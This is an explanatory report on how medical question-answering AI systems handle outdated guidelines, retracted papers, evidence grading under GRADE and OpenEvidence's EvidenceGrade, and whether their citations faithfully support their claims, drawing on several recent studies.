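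Giving a model the right edition helps more reliably. Bergamaschi and colleagues created 630 patient scenarios about advice that BMJ Best Practice had recently changed, and used a language model to grade the responses. The Gemini models followed the current advice in 70.9% of cases unaided. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the current article added 15.0. But every model did worse with the superseded article than with no document. A system that searches an out-of-date collection can therefore give worse answers than one that searches nothing, and its citations will make the outdated answers look well supported.

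Guidelines from the wrong country caused similar problems. The unaided models scored 11.1 points higher on scenarios set in the United States than on matching ones set elsewhere. Some answers to the international scenarios used British terms, such as 999 for the emergency number, but applied American criteria, which could easily mislead a British doctor. Giving the models the right regional article raised their scores on the international scenarios by 18.9 points.

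OpenEvidence, a working product, shows signs of the same pattern. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries used it to look up ten common conditions, and the answers to searches from the United States agreed better with management guidelines than the answers to searches from elsewhere. The study rests on 80 ratings by its own authors, so it is only suggestive.

A model given the right document may still not give a fully up-to-date answer. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models old recommendations together with evidence from the updated guidelines. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the 1,709 revisions but fully incorporated only 77.9%. However, a minor omission could count as a failure, and 91.6% of the model's answers were clinically correct. Recording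 a document's version cannot prevent such omissions, but a reader who has the new passage can spot what is missing.

To guard against outdated advice, SentryLine must quote a passage from the newer guideline before it flags a claim as outdated, which stops the model from relying on its memory. But the benefit is hard to see in the results. On questions that set an old standard beside the current one, SentryLine gave fully correct answers 59% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the same model scored 57% with no documents. With DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary keyword search scored higher than SentryLine, 62% to 51%.

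### Retracted studies

Journals retract papers when serious errors or fraud are discovered. The paper usually stays online with a notice attached, but older copies without the notice continue to circulate.

Language models are poor at identifying retracted papers from memory. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) on 161 high-profile retracted articles, without giving the models internet access. Journals had retracted all the articles at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so there was a good chance that the data covered the retractions. Given the title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B wrongly described 82% of the articles as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 88%. When a model recognised a retraction and explained it in detail, the explanation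 was usually wrong.

For 34,070 sound articles, the models made only 55 false claims of retraction when given the full text and 28 when given just the title and abstract. However, a model that nearly always answers "no" will raise few false alarms even if it cannot tell which articles have been retracted. Nearly half of the full-text responses also contained no answer in a usable form.

A different test produced many more false alarms. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. The list included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions. The chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers, compared with about 4.5% of those by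 other researchers called J. Boldt. They seem to have judged the papers partly by their author's reputation.

A system that can go online can check whether a paper has been retracted, because retractions are public. PubMed marks them in a machine-readable field, which *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) used to label more than 12,000 articles. Models also seem to recognise retractions that are clearly labelled. Three articles in Thelwall's sound set had titles beginning with "RETRACTED:", and the models that read the full texts identified them as retracted in eight of nine cases. An answering system should therefore look up the status of every paper when it answers, and show the result to both the model and the reader.

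Many tools with web access did not reliably warn users about retracted articles in 2025. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. Each tool was asked five questions per article, ranging from a request for an overview of the topic to a direct question about retraction. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are all aimed at researchers, did not do so for any article. When asked for an overview, the tools included the retracted article without a warning in two to eight of the 15 cases, depending on the tool.

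Labenbacher and colleagues assessed OpenEvidence separately. It did well on the overviews but poorly at identifying retractions, and it answered all five questions correctly for only two of 13 articles. The sample is small, and the tools have changed since. The overview results are also hard to interpret, since a tool may leave out a retracted paper just because its search missed it. Even so, the test included very well-known cases, such as Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between a childhood vaccine and autism.

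Out-of-date copies probably explain some of these failures. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how librarians at a New York cancer centre searched for a breast cancer paper that its journal had retracted in May 2025. PubMed and the publisher both displayed prominent warnings. SciSpace returned what appeared to be the original file, and when the librarians asked its chatbot about a retraction, it replied that the paper did not discuss this. Elicit, another research tool, showed "RETRACTED" throughout the paper's text but left it out of the summary, the part a busy reader is most likely to see.

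When a retracted paper has been replaced, a reader needs to see the retraction notice and a link to the replacement, so deleting every retracted paper from the collection would be too simple a remedy. For example, the 15 articles in the 2025 test included the original report of a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. The investigators withdrew it in 2018 because of problems with the randomisation, and published a corrected analysis that reached a similar conclusion. Systematic reviews are harder to deal with, because a review may have pooled a trial that was later retracted, yet carry no notice itself. To catch this, a system has to record which trials each review includes and check their status too.

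## Reliability: how far a source deserves belief

A doctor who can open the exact passage behind an answer still has to decide how far to believe that source. Software can easily apply the usual ranking, which puts systematic reviews above single trials, because databases like PubMed label many papers by type. But a poor systematic review can mislead a doctor more than a good trial.

Suppose that a systematic review of a sleeping pill pools six small trials in which the patients knew what they were taking. The search covered only one database and missed several trials that found no benefit. Then a trial of 3,000 people, who don't know whether they are taking the pill or a placebo, finds that the pill does nothing. A system with a fixed ranking of study types will still put the review first. The pooled result may even look more convincing than the six separate trials did, because pooling reduces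 the effect of chance but not a bias that all the trials share.

A careful reader can catch such a review with a checklist like AMSTAR, which covers points including how thoroughly the authors searched and whether they assessed the flaws in the trials. Using one takes skill and time. *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* applied checklists to 112 systematic reviews and found that individual human raters matched the human consensus 89% of the time.

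### How GRADE works

GRADE replaces the fixed ranking with a series of judgements. Its developers began work in 2000, when health organisations used many different grading systems, and more than 120 organisations now use or endorse it, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. For each outcome, reviewers rate the body of evidence, meaning all the relevant studies, so a single paper does not have a GRADE rating.

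According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, reviewers first define the patients, the treatments to compare and the outcomes that matter most to the people deciding. They then take the best estimate of the effect on each outcome, ideally from a systematic review. They initially rate evidence from randomised trials as high certainty and observational evidence as low.

Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each of five reasons:

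- Risk of bias. Flaws in the studies' design or conduct may have distorted the results.
- Inconsistency. The studies' results differ by more than chance would explain.
- Indirectness. The studies had different patients from the ones in question, or measured a stand-in such as blood pressure when patients care about strokes. A new operation tested in a specialised centre may also turn out differently in an ordinary hospital.
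- Imprecision. There are too few data to settle the decision. Reviewers look at the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and lower the rating if a doctor would decide differently at its two ends. A common rule of thumb, which *Infection prevention and control measures for Ebola and Marburg disease* applied, is to want at least 400 events (such as strokes), or 800 participants for an outcome measured on a scale.
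- Publication bias. Researchers or sponsors may have left disappointing results unpublished. This is the hardest to judge, because reviewers have to draw conclusions about studies they cannot see.

In rare cases, reviewers can raise the rating because the effect is very large, because higher doses produce larger effects, or because unmeasured differences between the groups would have hidden an effect. For example, if the people who took a drug were sicker to begin with and still did better, the drug probably works at least as well as the study suggests.

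The result is one of four levels of certainty. At high certainty, the reviewers are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate, and at moderate certainty they think it is probably close. At low certainty, the true effect might be markedly different from the estimate, and at very low certainty it probably is. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* lists the standard wording for each level: a treatment "reduces" a risk, "probably reduces" it or "may reduce" it, or its effects are "very uncertain". An answering system that drops the word "probably" presents moderate-certainty evidence as high-certainty evidence.

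### A worked example

Suppose that researchers ran five trials of the invented headache drug, each with 120 adults on the drug and 120 on a placebo. After three months, 240 of the 600 people on the drug (40%) had at least halved their headache days, compared with 180 of the 600 on placebo (30%). The difference is 10 percentage points. A reviewer who treats the five trials as one, for simplicity, calculates the 95% confidence interval like this:

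0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6/600 + 0.3 × 0.7/600) = 0.10 ± 0.054

The benefit is between 4.6 and 15.4 points. Suppose that patients would want the drug if it helped at least 3 more people in every 100. Blood tests showed serious liver injury in three people on the drug and one on placebo.

| Step | Headache days at least halved | Serious liver injury |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High, because all five trials were randomised | High, for the same reason |
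| Risk of bias | Down one level: the drug tasted bitter, so people could guess what they had, and they counted their own headaches | No change: a guess would not affect a blood test |
| Inconsistency | No change: the trials found benefits of 7 to 13 points, with overlapping intervals | No change: there are too few cases to compare trials |
| Indirectness | No change for adults under 65, who were the people in the trials | No change for adults under 65 |
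| Imprecision | No change: the whole interval lies above 3 points | Down two levels: with four cases, the drug could cause about 10 extra injuries per 1,000 people or prevent about 3 |
| Publication bias | No change: the researchers published every registered trial | No change |
| Certainty | Moderate | Low |

Reviewers usually take the lowest rating among the critical outcomes as the overall rating, so the certainty here is low if patients consider liver injury critical. For an 80-year-old, a reviewer might lower both ratings by another level for indirectness, because nobody over 65 took part. The same five papers can therefore provide moderate, low or very low certainty depending on the outcome and the patient, and a label on any one paper could not convey this.

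Certainty also differs from the strength of a recommendation. BMJ Best Practice explains that a strong recommendation means almost everyone would choose the treatment. A weak one means well-informed people would probably make different choices, so the doctor needs to discuss the options with the patient. Low certainty makes a weak recommendation more likely, but so do high costs, a close balance between benefit and harm, and wide differences in what patients value. Even if a very large new trial raised the certainty about the headache drug to high, a guideline might recommend it only weakly because many people would rather put up with headaches than risk liver damage.

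The American Heart Association rates the quality of evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, give the example of a heart scan for some patients with acute chest pain. The evidence is rated Level A, the highest, but the recommendation is only moderate in strength. An AI system that showed a single grade for both would misinform the doctor about one of them.

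### Automating the judgements

BMJ Best Practice warns that nobody can apply GRADE mechanically, and that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. But some steps are close to arithmetic, and software already does those well.

Kamso, Whittle and colleagues (2026) tested fixed decision rules against the consensus of human reviewers on 374 treatment comparisons. Where there was more than one study, the two agreed 99% to 100% of the time on three of the GRADE domains and 96% of the time on the overall rating. They always agreed where there was only one study, but this was the case for 292 of the 374 comparisons, and inconsistency between studies cannot arise there.

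Other tools have done less well. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested a program called URSE on 115 reviews from Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. URSE was 97% accurate on imprecision, which it judged from the number of participants, and 90% accurate on inconsistency, which it judged from a standard statistic, but only 73% accurate on risk of bias. Its overall rating matched the human one for 63.2% of the reviews (a kappa of 0.44). *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* reports roughly the opposite strengths for another tool, EvidenceGRADEr, which scored 0.78 for risk of bias but only 0.31 for inconsistency, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These uneven results suggest that a doctor should want to see the separate judgements as well as the final grade.

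Assessing risk of bias is hard to automate because it depends on what the researchers did, not just on their numbers. Reviewers now often use Cochrane's RoB 2 tool, which covers five areas of a trial: how the researchers randomised patients, whether patients got the intended treatment, how many results are missing, how the outcome was measured, and whether the researchers reported only favourable results. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* notes that language models had been more than 85% accurate with a simpler checklist, which mostly required them to find explicit statements in the text, but did worse with RoB 2.

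In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models matched the overall ratings in Cochrane reviews 57.5% of the time when judging the effect of being assigned to a treatment, and 70% of the time when judging the effect of sticking to it. But the human ratings were an imperfect standard. On selective reporting, the models matched the study's own reviewers 93.8% of the time and the Cochrane reviewers only 73.8% of the time, so the two groups of reviewers must have disagreed on at least a fifth of the trials. An older model did worse. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* found only slight to fair agreement between the model and Cochrane reviewers, partly because the two differed on how much a lack of blinding or some missing data mattered. Current models may do much better than any of these, but evaluating them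 will still require a better standard.

The GRADE Working Group is building its own official tool, GRADErater, which applies a set of decision rules to each domain under human oversight (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026, *AI-enabled GRADE*). The group is still testing a first version and plans to add generative AI later. *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* proposes another rule that the tool could adopt, to help reviewers decide whether inconsistency or imprecision is the main problem.

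Gordon Guyatt, who helped to develop GRADE, is working on an AI instrument for the same purpose and expects it to need a lot of human input. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists what reviewers must still specify or check, including the exact question, the source for patients' baseline risk, and the smallest effect that matters for each outcome. These choices can change the rating. If the reviewers of the headache drug had required 5 extra people in every 100 to benefit instead of 3, the confidence interval would have crossed the threshold and the certainty would have dropped from moderate to low. A doctor who reads only the final grade would not know that it depended on this choice.

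### What language models state about the strength of evidence

An answering system could skip all this and ask a language model how strong the evidence is. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested whether that works. The study collected 45,134 short medical claims from six public sources, of which 20,611 had a grade that could be converted to four levels from high to very low. It tested 22 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

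Tayebi Arasteh asked the model to grade each claim by choosing among the four levels. Tayebi Arasteh also trained a simple statistical classifier to predict the grade from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads, and tested the classifier on 3,093 claims it had not seen.

The median model stated the right grade 22.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random guessing, and eight worked examples in the prompt did not help. Without examples, six of the models could not produce a usable set of grades. The classifier was right 47% of the time. The paper concludes that models contain information about the strength of evidence that does not appear in their answers.

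There are good reasons to doubt that the activations hold much information about the strength of evidence. Almost half of the test claims had the grade "low", so a program that answered "low" every time would have been right 48.5% of the time, slightly more often than the classifier. A fairer measure is how often the classifier ranks a claim with a given grade above a claim without it. By that measure it scored about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the activations do contain some signal. But a program that only counted words and letter sequences in the claims scored 79%, and adding the activations to the word counts made the predictions worse. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifier on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its predictions were no better than chance. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The classifier had probably learned how people phrase weak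 and strong claims in particular sources.

The grades are also questionable. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials, and their grades reflected how each trial's risk-of-bias score compared with those of the other trials. GRADE, by contrast, rates a whole body of evidence. The models also saw only a one-sentence claim without the study behind it, which a human expert would struggle to grade too. Even so, a system should work out a grade from the studies rather than ask a model to supply one from the claim alone.

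Wang and Chen tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on questions from three kinds of source. They used GPT-4o to turn 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews into questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence". Other questions came from 2,581 recommendations by the American Heart Association and from 289 guidelines written as ordinary prose by professional societies and insurers. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 had no documents to consult in the main test.

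| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from Cochrane reviews | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| Naming the quality of evidence in those reviews | 32.1% | 38.8% |
| Judging whether the Heart Association's recommendations have evidence behind them | 94.0% | Not reported |
| Answering questions from prose guidelines | 56.3% | Not reported |

The 94% came from an easy task. Heart specialists seldom recommend something with no evidence behind it, so a model that always answered "yes" would probably have done well. GPT-4o-mini's errors clustered in recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion, where a doctor most needs a warning. The model also rated the quality of the evidence from 1 to 5. Its average ratings were in roughly the right order but ranged only from about 4.2 for the best evidence to 3.6 for the weakest, a difference few readers would notice.

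On the Cochrane questions, GPT-5 did well when the answer was "yes" and badly when there was too little evidence to answer. Its accuracy also rose with how often a review had been cited, from about 59% for the least cited reviews to 79% for the most cited. Models evidently learn the findings that people repeat, and these are not always the most reliable. Because GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, some of them are wrong. Wang and Chen checked 100 by hand and found 86 fully consistent with the source.

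### EvidenceGrade

In July 2026, OpenEvidence announced EvidenceGrade, a feature that grades the published evidence behind its answers while the doctor waits (OpenEvidence, 2026). The company had already labelled some references as highly relevant, new or from a top journal (OpenEvidence, *Why Was This Source Cited?*), but doctors can't tell from those labels how certain a finding is.

The chief executive, Daniel Nadler, described the method in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The system first decides whether a question is suitable for grading. It then scores every retrieved paper for quality, certainty and relevance. A model trained for the purpose weighs the strength of the study designs, how consistent and precise the results are across sources, and how directly they apply to the question. The answer then gets one letter:

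- A: the best designs achievable for the question, such as randomised trials, rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted cohorts or registries (studies that follow groups of patients over time), or current guidelines with strong recommendations.
- B: suitable designs with notable limitations, such as modest numbers of patients or stand-in outcomes.
- C: weaker sources such as narrative reviews and expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations.
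- D: case reports, laboratory studies or reasoning from biological mechanisms.
- U: the system cannot assign a grade.

OpenEvidence calls this a "novel method that builds on the GRADE framework" and a starting point that doctors will help improve. The description is fair, but nobody should call the letters GRADE ratings. The GRADE Working Group asks anyone who claims to have used GRADE to consider all eight reasons for lowering or raising a rating, to rate each important outcome separately, including harms, and to base the evidence tables on systematic reviews. It also discourages "modified" versions.

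EvidenceGrade differs from GRADE on nearly every point. It gives one letter to a whole answer, which may cover several outcomes. It grades whatever papers a quick search has found, and Nadler does not mention publication bias when describing how the model assigns grades. An answer can get an A based on observational studies, which start at low certainty in GRADE, or on a strong recommendation, which guideline panels sometimes make for reasons other than the certainty of the evidence. An answer based on the five headache trials would probably get an A or a B, and that letter would not show the doctor how little is known about the liver injuries.

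The scores for individual papers are not GRADE ratings. A score for one trial can reasonably describe its risk of bias, but GRADE also considers inconsistency and publication bias, which are properties of a group of studies.

iatroX's *EvidenceGrade vs GRADE* lists further limits that it says OpenEvidence acknowledges. A quick search may miss studies that found no effect. Several papers about the same patients can look like independent confirmation, and an answer that cites both a pooled analysis and one of its trials counts that trial twice. iatroX sells a rival product, but these are well-known problems in evidence synthesis that any automatic grader has to deal with.

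No independent test of EvidenceGrade seems to have appeared by December 2026. The existing systematic review of 11 studies of OpenEvidence predates the feature. Reviewers trained in GRADE could work through the same questions and compare their ratings with EvidenceGrade's letter grades, as iatroX's *How Should OpenEvidence EvidenceGrade Be Independently Validated?* proposes. It would be especially useful to know how often EvidenceGrade gives an A to evidence that the reviewers rate as low or very low in certainty, since that error could do the most harm.

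Even perfect grading of the evidence would not guarantee a good answer. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) argues that an answer can be flawed even when its evidence is sound. For example, an answer about the headache drug could cite all five trials and deserve its grade for the benefit, but omit the drug's possible effect on the liver.

### Curated collections and the open web

Developers can also deal with reliability earlier, by deciding which documents a system may search. A curated collection holds only sources that somebody has vetted, like the 57 cancer guidelines in SentryLine. A system that searches the open web can also find press releases, advertisements and retracted studies.

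Curation makes it harder for a bad source to get into an answer, and it lets the developer record the edition, region and certainty of each document in advance. But the quality of a curated collection depends on its editors. Kwag, González-Lorenzo and colleagues (2016), in *Providing Doctors With High-Quality Information*, assessed 23 online reference tools that their publishers claimed were evidence-based. They scored each tool from 0 to 15 on criteria such as whether its editors gave priority to systematic reviews, appraised studies critically and kept expert opinion separate from other evidence. BMJ Best Practice, DynaMed, UpToDate and three others got full marks, but about a quarter of the tools scored 4 or less. Only seven of the 23 used a formal system for grading the strength of recommendations. The assessment dates from 2014, so the scores are out of date, but a publisher's claim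 that its tool is evidence-based still needs checking.

Edited sources also have gaps, because editors take months to vet a new trial and choose topics that matter to their readers. Kwag and colleagues found no tools from low- or middle-income countries, so a doctor in rural Malawi may find little about local diseases and the drugs available there. OpenEvidence points out that formal reviews with graded evidence exist for only a fraction of clinicians' questions, which is its main argument for automatically grading the evidence on the rest.

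Wang and Chen's experiment gives a rough idea of what a wider search can add. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the abstract of the right Cochrane review, its accuracy rose from 60.3% to 91.6%. When they instead gave it up to three other PubMed abstracts, chosen by how closely they matched the question, its accuracy was 79.9%. For GPT-5, they estimated a smaller gain from these other abstracts, from 67.8% to 75.2%, by extrapolating from 500 questions it had got wrong. So when nobody has vetted a good source on a question, ordinary papers are much better than no source, but they are a poor substitute for a review when one exists. The benefit would probably be smaller on the open web, which is much less clean than PubMed.

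The sensible design is to search the curated collection first and search other sources only when the collection has no good answer, as AskTrip does. The system should also tell the doctor when it has used them.

### Rare diseases and clinical experience

A specialist in a rare disease might object that all these schemes undervalue what experienced doctors know. If only 200 people in the world have a disease, nobody will run a large trial. The best evidence may be a few case reports and the memory of a doctor who has treated 30 of them. Reviewers using GRADE will usually rate that evidence as very low certainty, and a system that searches only for reviews and guidelines will find nothing.

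This criticism of GRADE is only partly right. A rating of very low certainty means that little is known about a treatment's effect, but a doctor can still use the treatment. A guideline panel can also recommend a treatment on weak evidence, usually with a weak recommendation, and the doctor and patient then decide together. Reviewers can raise the rating without a trial if the effect is very large, as when nearly every untreated patient dies within a year and nearly every treated patient survives. Experience matters in the judgements too, since a doctor who knows the disease is well placed to judge whether a study of a related condition applies. But GRADE doesn't treat a doctor's confidence as evidence. Doctors remember striking recoveries, and patients who get worse may go elsewhere, so even an honest and experienced doctor can be wrong about a treatment for decades.

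The objection is much stronger against software that uses a ranking as a filter. A system that discards case reports will leave a doctor with nothing when 12 case reports would help. EvidenceGrade avoids this by judging evidence against the best designs achievable for the question, so a good registry of a rare disease can earn an A. But a doctor may assume that A means the same as one for a treatment tested in ten large trials. It would be better to report separately that the certainty is low and that no better evidence exists or is likely to.

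## Faithfulness: whether the answer says what its source says

A system can retrieve an excellent systematic review and still misreport it. If the review found that a drug helps adults under 65 and the answer recommends it for all adults, a doctor may prescribe it to an 80-year-old, wrongly believing that the review supports this.

An answer is faithful if it says what its source says, without adding, dropping or strengthening anything that matters. Support is a narrower idea, because a passage supports a claim only when the passage alone is enough to establish it. A claim is correct if it is true, whatever its source says. Verifiability is how easily a reader can check an answer against its sources.

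### How these properties come apart

An answer can have any of these properties and lack another. Most of these cases use the invented headache drug:

- Correct but unsupported: the answer says that 40% of people on the drug at least halved their headache days, and cites a survey of how common headaches are. The figure is right, but the survey doesn't mention the drug.
- Faithful but wrong: the answer accurately reports Andrew Wakefield's retracted 1998 paper and warns that a childhood vaccine may cause autism.
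- Supported in every sentence but unfaithful: the answer has a good citation for each sentence about the benefit but leaves out the liver injuries.
- Faithful but hard to verify: the answer summarises a 200-page guideline correctly without giving a page.
- Unfaithful but easy to verify: the answer claims that the drug "prevents headaches", next to a quote saying that it reduced them. The reader can see the exaggeration in seconds.

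The last case shows that verifiability is worth having because it makes mistakes easy to catch, even though it doesn't make an answer more accurate.

*MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses two common measures of support. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, read together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least part of the statement they are attached to. For example, if an answer makes four statements and its citations fully support three of them, recall is 75%. If the answer has five citations, and four support at least part of their statements but the fifth is about a different drug, precision is 80%.

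Neither number measures correctness. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8B, answer yes/no questions from BioASQ, then used a search to find citations for each sentence. When the model could consult documents before answering, its accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, but citation recall fell from 59% to 49%. They point out that a document can support a statement that is irrelevant to the question.

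### Copying the source or rewriting it

An extractive answer is copied from its source, while an abstractive answer rewords the source. Kell and colleagues advised in 2021 that answers should probably be extractive. Copying cannot change "may reduce" to "reduces" or 50 mg to 500 mg, and a reader can find the copied text in the source by searching for the exact words.

But a person or system still has to choose which words to copy. A system could take this sentence from a report on the headache drug: "After three months, 40% of participants taking the drug had at least halved their headache days." The sentence is accurate, but a reader will probably conclude that the drug helped four people in ten. Suppose the report's next sentence gives the figure for placebo as 30%. The drug then made the difference for only about one person in ten, and the extract is misleading because it omits the placebo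 figure.

Copying also works badly when the answer depends on several documents. If three reviews disagree, there may be no sentence in any of them that describes the disagreement, so the system has to write one.

In *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025) describe a compromise they built for questions about patients' notes. One component picks out the relevant sentences. A language model then drafts a template for the answer, and the system fills it with those sentences word for word. The researchers write that this prevents hallucinations. It does stop the model from altering a quotation, but the first component can still miss the sentence that matters, and the template can mislead. For example, a template that introduced a cautious finding with "The best treatment is" would exaggerate that finding.

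The 2021 advice is therefore sound for doses, thresholds and the exact wording of recommendations, where a small change can do harm. It is less useful for explaining what a body of evidence shows. For products that write their own sentences, the practical question is how well the citations support those sentences.

### How often citations support the claims

The short answer from older models is "about half the time or less", although the measurements are rougher than they look.

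In an early audit called SourceCheckup (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Wu and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the web sources that other models cited for medical questions supported their answers. According to Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, half or more of the responses lacked full support. Wang and colleagues note that even GPT-4 with a search engine often failed to give a fully supported answer, and *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that the failures occurred even where the links were valid. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

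Judging whole responses is also a harsh test, because one unsupported statement fails the whole response. If each statement independently had a 90% chance of being supported, a response with ten statements would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

In *VERICITE*, Ma, Chu and Fuhr (2026) had four models answer 500 BioASQ questions from retrieved PubMed abstracts and cite them, then checked whether the citations supported the sentences they were attached to. When the models received three or five abstracts, only 27% to 41% of the citations did. The share fell further with more abstracts. Supplying the documents that BioASQ lists as correct for each question improved the answers but hardly improved the citations. This suggests that much of the fault lies in how models write and cite, and that better search alone will not fix it.

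These percentages depend on the program used for judging, a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Such programs can be unreliable on medical text. Wang and colleagues compared several automatic judges with doctors and found that two specialised medical ones agreed with the doctors only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.26 at most). A general model, Mistral-7B, had a kappa of 0.62 with the doctors on whether citations fully supported a statement. The kappa between the doctors themselves was 0.83.

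Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked them to cite references from memory in seven formats. When a reference in one of the five ordinary formats matched a real PubMed article, the article did not support the claim 43% to 56% of the time for GPT-4o and 45% to 53% of the time for GPT-5, depending on the format.

When asked for only an article's PubMed number, GPT-4o and GPT-5 always gave one that led to an article, but the article did not support 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's. In one case, GPT-5 cited an article about imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers. A working link is therefore very weak evidence that the source is relevant.

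GPT-5 and GPT-4o had about the same share of unsupported claims, but GPT-5 made 19 to 36 claims per answer on average, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o and about 10 for human experts. A reader would therefore have several times as many unsupported claims to find in an answer from GPT-5 as in one from GPT-4o.

The true rates are probably lower, because the judge in this study, a small model also called Med-V1, read only titles and abstracts. When Jin and colleagues ran it on about 57,000 cited statements from 6,152 published clinical guidelines, it found support for only 54%. Guideline writers often rely on details in the body of a paper, so many of the remaining statements were probably accurate.

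Med-V1 flagged about 5% of the guideline statements as contradicting their source. Two annotators reviewed 100 of these and confirmed 32, of which 17 were about whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks. An AI system that quoted this guideline accurately would be faithful to it but would still repeat the error, and a doctor could discover the error only by checking the trial the guideline cites.

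### Exact quotes that prove too little

Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter design that pairs each claim with an exact quote proving all of it, so the reader can check the claim without opening another document.

The researchers sampled 74 subsections from four American guidelines, on high blood pressure (2025), cholesterol (2026), diabetes (2026) and preventing heart disease (2019). They had GPT-4o mini write three questions about each subsection, 222 in all. In each set, one question asked for a fact, one described an invented patient, and one asked how to discuss the matter with a patient.

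A single model then chose the relevant guideline sections for each question, and fourteen models from six companies answered from those same sections, so differences in search did not affect the comparison. The instructions were to write two or three short sentences, with a short, exact quote after each claim.

Each answer then went through four steps:

1. Software split the answer into sentences, and a language model picked out the ones that made a clinical claim.
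2. Software checked whether each claim had a citation.
3. Software checked whether the quote appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for cuts marked with an ellipsis.
4. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades other models' answers, read the question, the claim and its quotes. It decided whether the quotes supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it.

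Claude Opus 5 made 658 claims and attached at least one exact quote to 645 of them (98.0%). But the judge found that the quotes fully supported only 244 claims (37.1% of the 658), partially supported another 399, and did not support the other two.

Most of the missing proof was close at hand. In 345 of the 399 cases, the quote established part of the claim but left out a detail. Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, and it found exact text for the missing detail in 316 cases. The share of claims with full support somewhere in those sections was therefore:

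(244 + 316) / 658 = 560 / 658 = 85.1%

Claude Opus 5 was thus much more faithful than its quotes showed, and its main weakness was in choosing what to show the reader. The 85.1% figure may be somewhat too high, though, because software confirmed that the recovered text was in the guideline, but Zhang and colleagues do not describe a second check that it completed the claim.

The table gives results for eight of the fourteen models, as percentages of each model's claims. For the last column, Zhang and colleagues changed one instruction, asking for quotes that support every point of the claim instead of short quotes.

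| Model | Claims | With an exact quote | Fully supported by quotes | Including recovered text | Fully supported, changed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 535 | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
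| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% | 8.3% |

Even the best model, GPT-5 mini, did not fully support more than a fifth of its claims. Three small models failed at the earlier step of citing and copying quotes. Claude Haiku 4.5 often misquoted the guideline, and GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, so a reader can't tell which quote belongs to which claim.

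Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four kinds:

- Unsupported addition: the quote proves part of the claim but not all of it. This covered 347 of the 401 shortfalls for Claude Opus 5.
- Strength inflation (40 cases): the claim is firmer than the quote, for example "must" where the guideline has "should".
- Scope inflation (9 cases): the claim covers more people than the quote, for example all patients instead of those with diabetes.
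- Causal upgrade (5 cases): the quote reports that two things occur together, and the claim states that one causes the other.

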